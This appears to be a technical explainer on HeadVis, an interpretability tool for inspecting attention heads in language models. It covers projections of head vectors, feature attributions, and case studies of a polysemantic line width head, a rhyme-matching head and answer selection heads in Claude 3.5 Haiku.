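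Clicking on a head opens its passages, grouped by decile. Each token's color shows the largest attention weight that the token, as a query, gives to any position. Hovering over a token shows which positions it attends to, and pressing "t" recolors the passage by how strongly each token is attended to as a key. For example, if twenty words all attend to an earlier name, the initial coloring highlights the twenty words, and pressing "t" highlights the name instead.

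When the researcher picks a single connection, HeadVis can also break it down into features. QK attribution divides the attention score among pairs of query and key features, and OV attribution does something similar for what the head writes. With a server running, this works for any pair of positions. Without one, the frontend can show only attributions already calculated and saved.

All of this concerns one connection at a time. Suppose a head attends to a name if there is one and to a line break if there isn't, because names get higher scores. Explaining the line break's score would not reveal that a name would have scored higher. Luger and colleagues say their analyses so far would miss this kind of logic, and they don't know how common it is.

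### Projecting a head's vectors

Words that look different may be the same to a head, so the passages can suggest several behaviors where there is only one. HeadVis therefore also plots the head's internal vectors. Luger and colleagues select the query-key pairs with the largest outputs, and collect the query vector, the key vector and the output for each. The output for query $i$ and key $j$ is

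$$o_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

This is the part of the head's output at $i$ that comes from $j$. Selecting pairs by this vector's length gives little importance to a large attention weight on a near-zero value vector, so this view is less vulnerable to sinks than the passage ranking.

A GPT-2 query has 64 entries, and nobody can look at 64 dimensions. PCA (principal component analysis) reduces them to a few by keeping the directions along which the vectors vary most. It first subtracts the average vector, then finds the direction with the greatest variance, then the direction with the greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If $\bar z$ is the average and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the first two directions, a vector $z$ appears on the plot at

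$$\big(u_1 \cdot (z - \bar z),\; u_2 \cdot (z - \bar z)\big)$$

If a head has two behaviors with very different queries, the plot may show two separate clusters. Luger and colleagues use such clusters to form hypotheses, because PCA can show clusters that don't match the head's behaviors and can hide differences between behaviors. For example, the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. The first principal component is therefore the first entry, which accounts for 90 percent of the total variance. A plot of this component alone shows two clusters, at 3 and −3. If the head's two behaviors correspond to second entries of 1 and −1, each cluster contains one vector from each behavior, and the plot doesn't show the difference between the behaviors.

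Real clusters can also have no effect on where the head attends. A query affects attention only through its dot products with keys. If the queries vary greatly along a direction in which every key has a component of zero, PCA will show that variation prominently even though it doesn't change any attention score.

The repository also supports UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which tries to keep neighboring points together. It links each point to its nearest neighbors and gives a neighbor at distance $d$ a weight of

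$$w = e^{-(d - \rho)/\sigma}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the nearest neighbor and $\sigma$ adjusts for how crowded the region is. If $\rho = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, neighbors at distances 2, 3 and 5 get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. UMAP then arranges the points on a plane, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. It can separate groups that lie along curves, which PCA often can't. But it distorts larger distances, so a wide gap between two clusters on a UMAP plot doesn't show that the head treats them very differently.

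The researcher can draw a loop around a cluster, label it and save it. With a server, they can also see where the vectors from a new sentence fall in the existing plot.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's repository on GitHub contains a complete frontend and two unfinished Python files. The file data_pipeline.py is for the script that scans the dataset, and server.py is for live operations. Both describe in detail what each function must produce, but the user has to write the functions. Luger and colleagues suggest giving the files to Claude with a short request that names the model, the dataset and the layers to study.

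| Operation | What the user needs | What the release contains |
|---|---|---|
| Browse heads, passages and plots | Files from a dataset scan | Working frontend, specification for the scan |
| See attention on a new sentence | The model and its tokenizer | Specification |
| Place a new sentence in the PCA plot | The model and the saved PCA directions | Specification |
| Calculate new attributions | The model and a sparse dictionary | Specification |
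| Rank all heads on a chosen pair | The model | Nothing |

The paper and the repository seem to disagree about whether the open-source release includes custom-sequence input, which lets a user type a sentence and see a head's attention on it. Luger and colleagues write in the paper that it does not, but the repository lists a server function for this, add_custom_sequence, and uses it as an example of what to ask Claude to write. Users who want the feature have to build it, probably because Anthropic kept its own working version and released only a description of what the function should do.

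At Anthropic, a researcher who wants to know how information reached a position can pick two tokens and list the heads that connect them most strongly. None of the six server functions in the repository does this. The feature should not be hard to add, because a single run of the model produces every head's attention pattern, and the program would only have to look up one weight in each pattern and sort the results.

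HeadVis also has no function for removing a head or changing its output, so researchers need other software to test whether the model uses that output.

The specifications define the file format strictly, but a correctly formatted file can still contain wrong numbers. For example, a script might calculate the induction score from attention to the earlier copy itself instead of the token after it. The frontend would display the result without flagging the error, and the wrong heads would appear at the top. Testing a new script first on a model whose induction heads are already known is a sensible precaution. Anthropic does not maintain the code or accept contributions to it, so users have to find and fix such errors themselves.

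### The version on Neuronpedia

Most people can avoid this work by using Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models. Lin and Chanin announced on June 9, 2026 that it offered HeadVis for 37 models, covering more than 36,000 heads. All the passages come from pile-uncopyrighted, a version of the Pile (a large public text collection) with copyrighted parts removed. Using one dataset makes it easier to compare models, but provides no way to check whether a pattern is peculiar to that dataset.

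A "Head Finder" lists the heads with the highest values on one of four metrics: induction score, previous-token score, entropy or self-attention. Within a passage, orange lines run from the selected token to the positions it attends to, and gray lines show which later tokens attend to it. Each head has its own web address, and researchers can download the metrics and passages.

Neuronpedia lists only every fourth layer of Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For the 0.8B model, this gives 48 heads, while Lin and Chanin count 192. The other layers are missing probably because these models use ordinary softmax attention only in every fourth layer, and the mechanism in the others produces no attention pattern to display. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia lists all 80 layers, with 64 heads in each.

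Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced updates to HeadVis on July 10. No published research seems to have used the tool since its release, so the evidence for its usefulness comes almost entirely from Anthropic's case studies.

### Other attention viewers

Researchers began building tools to display attention soon after transformers appeared. BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), shows attention within a single prompt, for one head or for the whole model. A later tool, exBERT, added a search for similar cases in an annotated collection of text. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots queries and keys from many passages together. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger helps researchers find the components behind a particular output, and *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* compares heads across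 several models.

| Tool | Text | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz | One prompt | Attention patterns and the query and key entries behind them |
| exBERT | One prompt, plus similar cases from a collection | Attention patterns |
| AttentionViz | Many passages | Queries and keys, attention patterns |
| Transformer Debugger | One prompt, plus dataset examples | Heads, neurons and features that contribute to an output |
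| Attention motifs | Many prompts | Similarities between heads' attention patterns |
| HeadVis | Many passages | Attention patterns, head vectors and the features behind a connection |

AttentionViz is the closest to HeadVis. It puts a head's queries and keys in the same plot, so that a query tends to lie near the keys it attends to. The two groups of vectors often start far apart, so Yeh and colleagues add the same vector $v$ to every key to bring them together. This changes all the scores for a given query $q$ by the same amount:

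$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$$

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights, and so the attention pattern, unchanged. A joint plot of queries and keys makes it easier to see which ones go together than HeadVis's separate plots do. But it does not show what information moves between the two positions, which Yeh and colleagues left for further work. HeadVis shows the head's outputs and uses attributions to show the features on both sides. Luger and colleagues say the head that selects answers would have been much harder to understand without feature attributions.

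Transformer Debugger works in the opposite direction. The user starts with a prompt and a behavior, and the tool finds heads, neurons and features that contribute to that behavior. The LM Transparency Tool by Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) also traces a single prediction back through the model. Both tools are better than HeadVis for finding which heads matter for a given answer, but starting from one prompt has the same limits as testing a head on one task.

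HeadVis leaves it to the researcher to describe what a head does, whereas OpenAI wrote a program for Transformer Debugger that uses a language model to describe heads in words. Users have applied that program to dictionary features, and the samples on Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page include 'attends to the token "iPhone" from the token "Android"'. This description is easy to check but very narrow, and another passage might show that the real pattern is about competing products.

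The attention-motifs project is more useful than HeadVis for finding heads similar to a known one. It calculates a set of handmade measurements for each attention pattern and reduces them with PCA, so each head becomes a cloud of points. Heads with similar clouds are close together on a map, which a researcher can use to look for heads in other models that resemble an odd one they have found. HeadVis can match heads only by the few metrics on its scatter plot.

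## Reading dataset examples: a head with three unrelated behaviors

Anthropic's researchers already knew one of the four heads in the HeadVis case studies as a line width head, because it helps Claude 3.5 Haiku work out how long the lines of a text are. That name came from a single task, so the head was worth examining again on ordinary text.

### The line-breaking task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To predict such text well, a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the period after it, so it does not fit. The model gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

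This is harder than it looks, because a model receives tokens and nothing in the input states how many characters each one has. The computation has four steps:

1. Count the characters since the last newline.
2. Work out the line width from earlier lines.
3. Compare the two to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Check whether the next word fits.

Attention heads do most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified head that attends to the previous newline by default and shifts a fixed weight $\alpha$ to each token after it. The newline adds nothing to the output. Every other token $t$ adds a vector in the same direction $u$, with a length proportional to its number of characters $c_t$:

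$$\text{output} = \sum_t \alpha\, c_t\, u = \alpha \Big(\sum_t c_t\Big) u$$

With a limit of 40 characters per line, the first line of the Gettysburg Address, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and the second, "fathers brought forth on this continent,", has 40. If every word and the comma are single tokens, both lines have seven tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the attention pattern is then the same for both lines, and the newline keeps a weight of 0.65. But the outputs have lengths of 1.7 and 2.0, reflecting the difference in line length.

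The real model divides this work among several heads. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 is perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Each head attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. That number differs between heads, so each contributes most of its information at a different distance from the newline.

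At the end of a line, the character count since the previous newline is the width of that line. Gurnee and colleagues found that newline tokens have their own features for line width, and that the model seems to compute them with a similar counting method but partly different heads. They suspect that the method needs adjusting when the current token is a newline. Luger and colleagues examined one of these line width heads, which relies on character-counting heads in the previous layer.

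Other heads, called boundary heads, then compare the current count with the width stored by the line width heads. A boundary head attends to the previous newline when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is almost full. Gurnee and his co-authors did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

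### Three behaviors on ordinary text

When Luger and colleagues opened this head in HeadVis, they saw it attending between newlines, as expected. They also saw two behaviors that have no obvious connection with line width:

| Behavior | Query | Key | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Last three digits | "1" | In 1776, from "776" to "1" |
| Long words | Later piece of the word | Earlier piece | In "interpretability", from "ability" to "interpret" |
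| Newlines | Newline | Earlier newline | From the end of a line to the end of an earlier one |

The first two behaviors exist because of the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit and also splits many long words. Luger and his co-authors kept browsing examples and found few outside the three behaviors.

Years and long words are arguably one behavior, since in both the head connects pieces of something the tokenizer split, and the later piece is hard to interpret without the earlier one. The head would then have two behaviors, joining pieces and measuring lines. Looking at more tokens would not show whether this is right, because the head may treat different tokens alike.

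### Clusters in the head's vectors

Luger and colleagues used the PCA view in HeadVis as a quick check on this, plotting the queries (Q), keys (K) and outputs (O) separately for the pairs with the largest outputs.

A single combined plot could have hidden a case where years and long words had separate clusters of queries and keys but overlapping outputs. The head would then be recognizing two situations but writing the same kind of information in both, which would favor the objection. The researchers left out the value vectors because each output is its value vector multiplied by a fixed matrix and the attention weight, so a plot of the values would look much like the plot of the outputs.

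Years, long words and newlines formed distinct clusters in all three plots, within the first few principal components. This counts against treating years and long words as one behavior. The newline pairs were among those with large outputs, so the head was writing something when it attended from one newline to another. This matters because the character-counting heads use the previous newline as an attention sink, and similar attention here could have meant that the head was mostly idle.

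The colors in the plots came from hand-written rules about tokens. For example, a pair counted as a year if the key was "1", the query was a three-digit number and the two were adjacent. PCA did not use these rules, so nothing forced the colors to match the clusters. But if some long-word pairs belonged to a fourth behavior, they would have the same color as the rest. The year rule would also accept a price or a population of 1450 if the tokenizer splits those numbers the same way.

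Some separation between the clusters was likely whatever the head does. Every year pair has the same key token, and every newline pair has a newline on both sides. In an early layer, the vector at a position still depends heavily on the token there, so these keys would probably form tight groups in many other heads too. A useful control would be to pass the same pairs through another head in the same layer and check whether they cluster as clearly. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control for a boundary head, which aligned the vectors for character count and line width almost perfectly, with a small offset. With a random head in the same layer, the two sets of vectors showed almost no relation.

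Luger and his co-authors use PCA only as a source of hypotheses, because the clusters it shows might not affect where a head attends. They add that a head's structure could in principle make PCA as misleading as possible, although they have found PCA useful in practice.

### The missing years

For the years behavior, the head appeared to attend from the last three digits to the "1" in any year from 1000 to 1999. This description seemed complete, and feature attributions agreed with the attention patterns. In individual examples, the attributions paired a key feature for "the current token is 1" with a query feature for the particular three digits.

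Luger and colleagues tested this by changing only the year in a prompt. The head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986, but not for 1987 to 1999. The obvious rule is wrong for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but those 13 are much more common in modern text than most of the others.

Dataset examples don't reveal this kind of limit well because they show where the head is active. A reader who sees the head connect the pieces of 1776, 1865 and 1945 has little reason to wonder why 1994 is missing. Attributions have the same weakness because researchers usually run them on connections that are already strong. A sweep covers every year, including those for which the head does nothing.

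The fixed prompt also narrows down the cause, because everything before the last three digits is identical in every version and no position can receive information from later ones. The key at "1" is therefore the same for 1986 and 1987. The difference must come from the position of the last three digits, either from its query or from its key, which affects how much attention is left for "1". Luger and his co-authors do not explain why the head would treat "986" and "987" differently. They varied the number in only one prompt, and the cutoff might fall elsewhere in another, where the head would divide its attention among different tokens.

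Browsing was enough to notice the years behavior, but a rule that predicts it must also hold for years nobody has looked at. There is no such rule yet for long words. The head "frequently" attends between their pieces, but it is unclear which words it skips. Researchers could run a similar sweep by placing every multi-token word from a dictionary in the same sentence.

The newline behavior may have exceptions as well. When Gurnee and colleagues examined the heads important for character counting on more varied text, some that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attended to the string "@@" instead. This string marks the start of a section in a git diff, which lists the changes between two versions of a program, so it might be a useful place for a model to start counting. They do not say whether the head with three behaviors is one of these heads.

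When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model's newline prediction got worse. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction came mostly from code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. So attention that makes sense in one kind of document can cause errors in another, and a researcher would be unlikely to guess this from examples of ordinary prose.

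### How strong the case is

Luger and colleagues say they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, and the evidence supports them. The three behaviors are visible in the attention patterns, and the clusters in the outputs suggest that the head also writes different things. The head would still be polysemantic if years and long words turned out to be one behavior, because measuring lines is unrelated to either.

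The finding that the three behaviors cover most of the head's activity comes from browsing, and the main gap is that nobody measured how much each one accounts for. An automatic classification like the one for the four-layer model should be possible here, because the token rules already exist. Applying them to a random sample of pairs with large outputs would give a share for each behavior and for the remainder. Browsing is less reliable, partly because it could easily miss a fourth behavior with diffuse attention, which would rank low in HeadVis.

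The researchers also do not report removing the head on years or long words to see whether the model's predictions get worse. They picked this head because its behaviors separated so cleanly, so it can't show how common such heads are. But they found it without much searching and expect to find more.

### Splitting the head

Luger and his co-authors propose a more direct test. Researchers would look for the weights of three new heads, each with only one of the behaviors, and check that together they reproduce the output of the original. If $h_i$ is the original head's output at position $i$, the goal is

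$$h_i \approx h_i^{\text{years}} + h_i^{\text{words}} + h_i^{\text{newlines}}$$

for ordinary text in general, including positions where the head does very little.

Each new head would need an attention sink for positions where its behavior does not apply. Otherwise, the original head should be easy to split, because its three behaviors start from different kinds of query (digits, pieces of words and newlines) and so rarely compete for attention at the same position.

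Researchers would have to check both that the new heads' summed output matches the original's and that each new head is inactive on the other two behaviors, so the years head, for example, should be inactive on long words and newlines. Without the second check, one new head could copy the original while the other two did nothing, and the sum would still match. It would also help to try the same procedure on a head that seems to have a single behavior. If that head split just as easily, a successful split would be weak evidence of polysemanticity.

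A split that passed these checks would also let researchers measure how much each new head contributes across ordinary text, filling the gap in the current evidence. It would not show that each new head produces its behavior alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether other heads contribute to these behaviors, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which used a different method to divide attention weights into simpler parts, found that most of those parts span several heads.

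## Tracing attention to features: rhyme matching and answer selection

The head with three behaviors was easy to interpret because the tokens it connected showed what it was doing, but often the tokens are not enough. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the word "gleam" in a poem to an earlier line break. All line breaks are the same token, so the token can't explain why the head picks that one. The explanation must lie in the contents of the residual stream at the two positions, which researchers examine with feature attributions. Kamath and colleagues described the method in July 2025, and Luger and colleagues built it into HeadVis.

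### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Take a query position $i$ and a key position $j$. A sparse dictionary rewrites the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a fixed bias vector $b$ and an error $e$, which is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n c_n f_n + b + e_j$$

The attention score multiplies these two vectors together through the head's query and key matrices. A product of two sums is a sum of products, as in $(p+q)(r+s) = pr + ps + qr + qs$, and the same expansion works here. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which shrinks every term equally, it gives

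$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, c_n \left(f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

This is QK attribution. Each term in the sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature. It is the product of their activations, which depend on the passage, and their interaction (the number in parentheses), which depends only on the head's weights and the two features.

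Suppose two features are active at each position. The query features have activations 3 and 1, the key features have activations 2 and 1, and the four interactions are 0.8, 0, 0.1 and −0.5:

| | Key feature K1 (activation 2) | Key feature K2 (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature Q1 (activation 3)** | 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| **Query feature Q2 (activation 1)** | 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 |

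The score is 4.8 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 4.5, and nearly all of it comes from the interaction between Q1 and K1. Removing Q1 would lower the score by 4.8, and removing K1 would lower it by 5.0. Crediting each feature with the full drop would assign 9.8 points of a 4.5-point score, so the credit belongs to the pair.

Real positions have many more active features. With 50 on each side there are 2,500 pairs, so Kamath and his co-authors sort the terms by size and show the largest ones with a description of each feature. HeadVis can also add up all the terms that involve one feature to get that feature's marginal attribution, which is 5.0 for K1 and −0.5 for K2. Marginals simplify the diagrams, but a feature that adds 4 points through one partner and subtracts 4 through another has a marginal of zero and looks irrelevant.

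The remaining terms involve the bias or the error:

| | Key features | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query features** | A match between two properties | The same for every key | Unexplained |
| **Query bias** | A pull toward this key from any query | The same for every key | Unexplained |
| **Query error** | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained |

In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the query bias interacted with key features for names, which suggests that those heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is. The key bias, however, adds the same amount to every key's score, so a term with the key bias could rank first in the list without affecting where the head attends.

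Two common design choices complicate the arithmetic. Many models rescale the residual stream before a head reads it. Kamath and colleagues treat this rescaling as a fixed linear step and apply it to each feature first. In models that adjust queries and keys for position, the interaction between two features also depends on how far apart they are, and some of the score comes from position alone.

### Attributing what the head writes

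OV attribution does the same for the content a head moves. It pairs a value feature, active at the attended position, with an output feature, active at the query position. In the version Kamath and colleagues give, the contribution of one pair is

$$A_{ij}\; c_n\, a_m \left(g_m^\top W_O W_V f_n\right)$$

where $f_n$ is the value feature, $g_m$ is the output feature and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. If the activations are 2 and 3, the interaction is 0.5 and the weight is 0.9, the contribution is 2.7. With a weight of 0.1 it falls to 0.3. The formula takes the weight as given, so it can show what a head copied but not why it attended there.

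An output feature may also be active because of an MLP layer or another head. OV attribution measures only how far this head's output pushes in the feature's direction. Because the formula multiplies by the output feature's activation, a push toward a feature that stayed inactive has an attribution of zero.

Calculating the same quantity for every head in a layer shows which heads carry information between two features. Kamath and colleagues call these numbers head loadings. A researcher can use them to start from a model's answer and find the heads worth examining.

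### One dictionary for all layers

Attributions can only be as good as the dictionary that supplies the features. Features often persist from one layer to the next, so training a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer duplicates them. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical model that combines two features into a third over several layers. Separate autoencoders would produce 13 features in this case, while an ideal dictionary would have three.

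A crosscoder avoids the repetition by covering several layers at once. HeadVis uses a weakly causal crosscoder, in which each feature reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and every later one. If feature $k$ reads from layer $\ell_k$, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{x}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k:\, \ell_k \le \ell} a_k\, f_k^{(\ell)}$$

A feature's activation $a_k$ is the same in every layer, but its vector $f_k^{(\ell)}$ can change. Lindsey and his co-authors found that most features' vectors changed direction substantially from layer to layer, though much less than chance would produce. An attribution for a head in layer 12 must therefore use each feature's layer-12 vector. Each feature still keeps one identity throughout the model, so a researcher can recognize it in heads many layers apart.

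This arrangement can produce misleading attributions. If a feature reads from layer 3 and a later layer erases it on some passage, the crosscoder still uses the activation from layer 3. An attribution in layer 12 would then credit a feature that is no longer there, and the error term would have to compensate. Lindsey and colleagues warn more generally that the causal mechanism a crosscoder describes probably differs from the one in the model.

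Dictionaries can also break one quantity into many features. Gurnee and colleagues, who also used a 10-million-feature weakly causal crosscoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, found ten features that together represent the number of characters in the current line, with two or three active at a time. If a head compares that count with a line width stored in the same way, an attribution could list nine feature pairs for a single comparison.

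### A head that matches rhymes

When Luger and colleagues opened the "gleam" head in HeadVis, they first noticed ordinary induction. The head attended from the second half of "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But the strongest connection in the passage started at "gleam", a word that had not appeared before. The tokenizer splits "gleam" in two, and both pieces attended to the line break after "dream".

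They ran attributions on the connection from the second piece. The largest terms have the same form as in literal induction:

| | Literal induction | The head at "gleam" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature** | Current token is X | "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| **Key feature** | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| **Value feature** | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
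| **Output feature** | Say Y | Say a line break |

The head matches a sound where a literal induction head would match a token, and then copies in the usual way. This fuzzy matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, so someone who studied only the OV circuit could not tell the head from a literal induction head.

Here the head raises the probability that the line ends after "gleam". This makes sense in rhyming verse, because a word that rhymes with the end of an earlier line probably ends its own. It doesn't affect the choice of rhyme, since "gleam" is already in the text. The key also depends on an earlier part of the model. A line break has no sound, so something must have moved information about the sound of "dream" one position forward, as a previous-token head does in literal induction.

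"Dream" and "gleam" end in the same letters as well as the same sound, so the claim that the head matches sounds depends on the descriptions of the features. If the claim is right, the head should still attend to the line break when "dream" is replaced with "scheme", which rhymes with "gleam" but is spelled differently. It should attend less when the replacement is "bread", which shares the "ea" but not the sound. Luger and colleagues do not report a test like this, and a single connection can't show how many other sounds the head matches.

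### How Claude 3.5 Haiku picks an answer

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. Anthropic had already traced this answer with an attribution graph, a diagram that follows an output back through the features that produced it. Those graphs held the attention patterns fixed, so this one showed only that the model said "B" because there was a "B" among the options. It didn't explain why the model chose B over A or C.

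Head loadings pointed to a fairly small group of heads that carried the letter to the end of the prompt. QK attributions then showed why these heads attended to option B. A "correct answer" feature was active there on the key side. It interacted with the query-side bias, which gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, and with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens that tendency.

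To test this, the researchers steered the model by weakening its "correct answer" feature on answer B. In two further versions, they also strengthened the feature on answer A or answer C. They changed it only on the key side, so any change in the model's answer had to come from a change in where the heads attended. Kamath and his co-authors think the results confirm the mechanism.

The researchers were less able to explain where the "correct answer" feature comes from. It seemed to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question itself. Beyond that, the graph led mostly to errors in the dictionary. The account therefore explains how the model retrieves an answer it has already marked as correct, but not how it recognizes that answer.

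Research on other models partly supports this account. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) point out in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that a multiple-choice question requires a model both to work out the answer and to produce the right letter for it. They found that the line break after each option often holds a strong signal about whether that option is correct. The model's choice becomes readable right after the last option, and the model attaches the letter later.

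The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* objects that if the options come before the question, a model can't mark the correct one while reading it, because no position receives information from later ones. Some Llama 3 models still do well in that layout. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8 percent with the options first. The post also lists the heads that contribute most directly to the right answer for three pairings of a model and a question type. In each pairing, the top heads were the same for both layouts, in the same order.

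The author concludes that a "correct answer" feature can't be the main mechanism in these models. That may be too strong, because a list of heads doesn't show what the heads respond to. As the author acknowledges, the same heads could use one kind of match when the question comes first and another when it comes last. Still, the result rules out "attends to the correct answer feature" as a full description of these heads, at least in Llama.

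### Rival positions and missing terms

The options in a multiple-choice question compete for attention, and QK attribution explains one score at a time. Suppose the correct option has a score of 2 and the others have scores of 1 and 0. The correct option gets a weight of 0.67. Now suppose some other feature raises the score of the first wrong option from 1 to 3:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^3 + e^0} \approx 0.26$$

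The correct option has lost most of its attention weight, but its score is still 2 and its attributions are unchanged. A researcher who looked only at that connection would find the "correct answer" term intact and nothing to show that the weight had dropped.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the other positions too, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. When there is one obvious rival, simple arithmetic helps. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

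$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

Subtracting one list of attributions from the other therefore shows why the head attends more to $j$ than to $k$. Anything the two positions have in common, such as being an answer option, cancels out. This doesn't work as well when the attention weight is divided among dozens of positions, because there is no single position to compare against.

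Researchers at Anthropic found a case like this in November 2025. They wrote 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly, then added a statement to each one suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. The model still usually represented the right option as correct, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on it than on the wrong option in about 93 percent of the questions. But the heads that normally attend to the right option now often attended to the wrong one.

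The usual positive term was still there, but a query feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative now interacted negatively with key features for harmful phrases. This lowered the correct option's score, often below that of the incorrect one. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature, although the researchers had first expected it to.

To judge whether the interaction was large, the researchers compared it with those of 1,000 random feature pairs in a typical head of this kind. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. If the interactions follow a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 would be at least that negative, or roughly 30 billion of the 100 trillion possible pairs in a dictionary with 10 million features. Better evidence comes from weakening the refusal feature, which brought accuracy back up to 93 percent. Weakening it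 only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

The results on the key side were less consistent. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. This may be because several features represent harm, or because the dictionary's errors also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not fully describe. In the worked example above, four terms added up to the full score of 4.5. If the true score had been 7, the other 2.5 points would have come from bias and error terms, and a list of feature pairs could leave them out and still look convincing.

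### The answer selection head on ordinary text

The November study introduced the name "answer selection head" for any head that attends to correct answers when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, even if the head also does other things. Luger and colleagues wanted to know what one of these heads does in ordinary text, where multiple-choice questions are rare.

The passages gave only a vague idea of what the head does. PCA plots had separated the behaviors of the line width head, but for this head they showed a single cloud each for the queries, keys and outputs. This isn't evidence that the head has only one behavior, because the plots could look the same if it had hundreds, each with its own small region.

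Luger and colleagues turned to attributions, which were more consistent. In every example they examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position, much as an induction head does. The QK circuit matched a key feature marking some content as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce that content. Their examples include the quiz, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. They describe the head as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity is about to come up.

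On this account, much of the computation happens in earlier layers, which identify the correct answer, or the part of a dialogue that matters next, and mark it in the residual stream. The head then attends to the marked position and copies the information there.

This might also explain the puzzle about options that come before the question. Their keys could not mark which option is correct, but they could represent each option's content, and the query could represent what the question asks for. A head that matches on relevance in a broad sense could then work with either order. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the Llama heads may work differently from the one in Claude.

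### One behavior or several with the same form

The quiz, the sentiment classifier and the dialogue have similar attributions but share no features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one general behavior, or many separate ones that happen to follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues looked for an answer in the head's virtual weights. A virtual weight measures how strongly the model's matrices connect two features, whether or not the features ever occur together. The interactions in the worked example (0.8, 0, 0.1 and −0.5) are virtual weights. An attribution multiplies these weights by the activations in one passage, so it can reveal only pairs of features that are active there.

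With 100 trillion pairs, nobody can read all the virtual weights of even one head. The researchers instead took the "correct answer" feature, multiplied it by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$\text{similarity}(f, g) = \frac{(W_K f) \cdot (W_K g)}{\lVert W_K f\rVert\, \lVert W_K g\rVert}$$

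A small example shows how features that start out unrelated can become identical to a head. Let the residual stream have three entries and the keys two, with

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, but $W_K$ turns both into the key (1, 0), so no query can give them different scores. The feature (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 1), so a query can still score it differently from the other two.

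Similarly, the answer selection head seems to treat many kinds of relevance alike. After the projection, the features closest to "correct answer" were other ways of marking content as relevant, not specifically about multiple choice. These features had been nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. The researchers saw the same on the query side. For comparison, they ran the analysis on a years feature in the line width head, and its closest matches were all about years. That head thus seems to keep years separate from its other behaviors.

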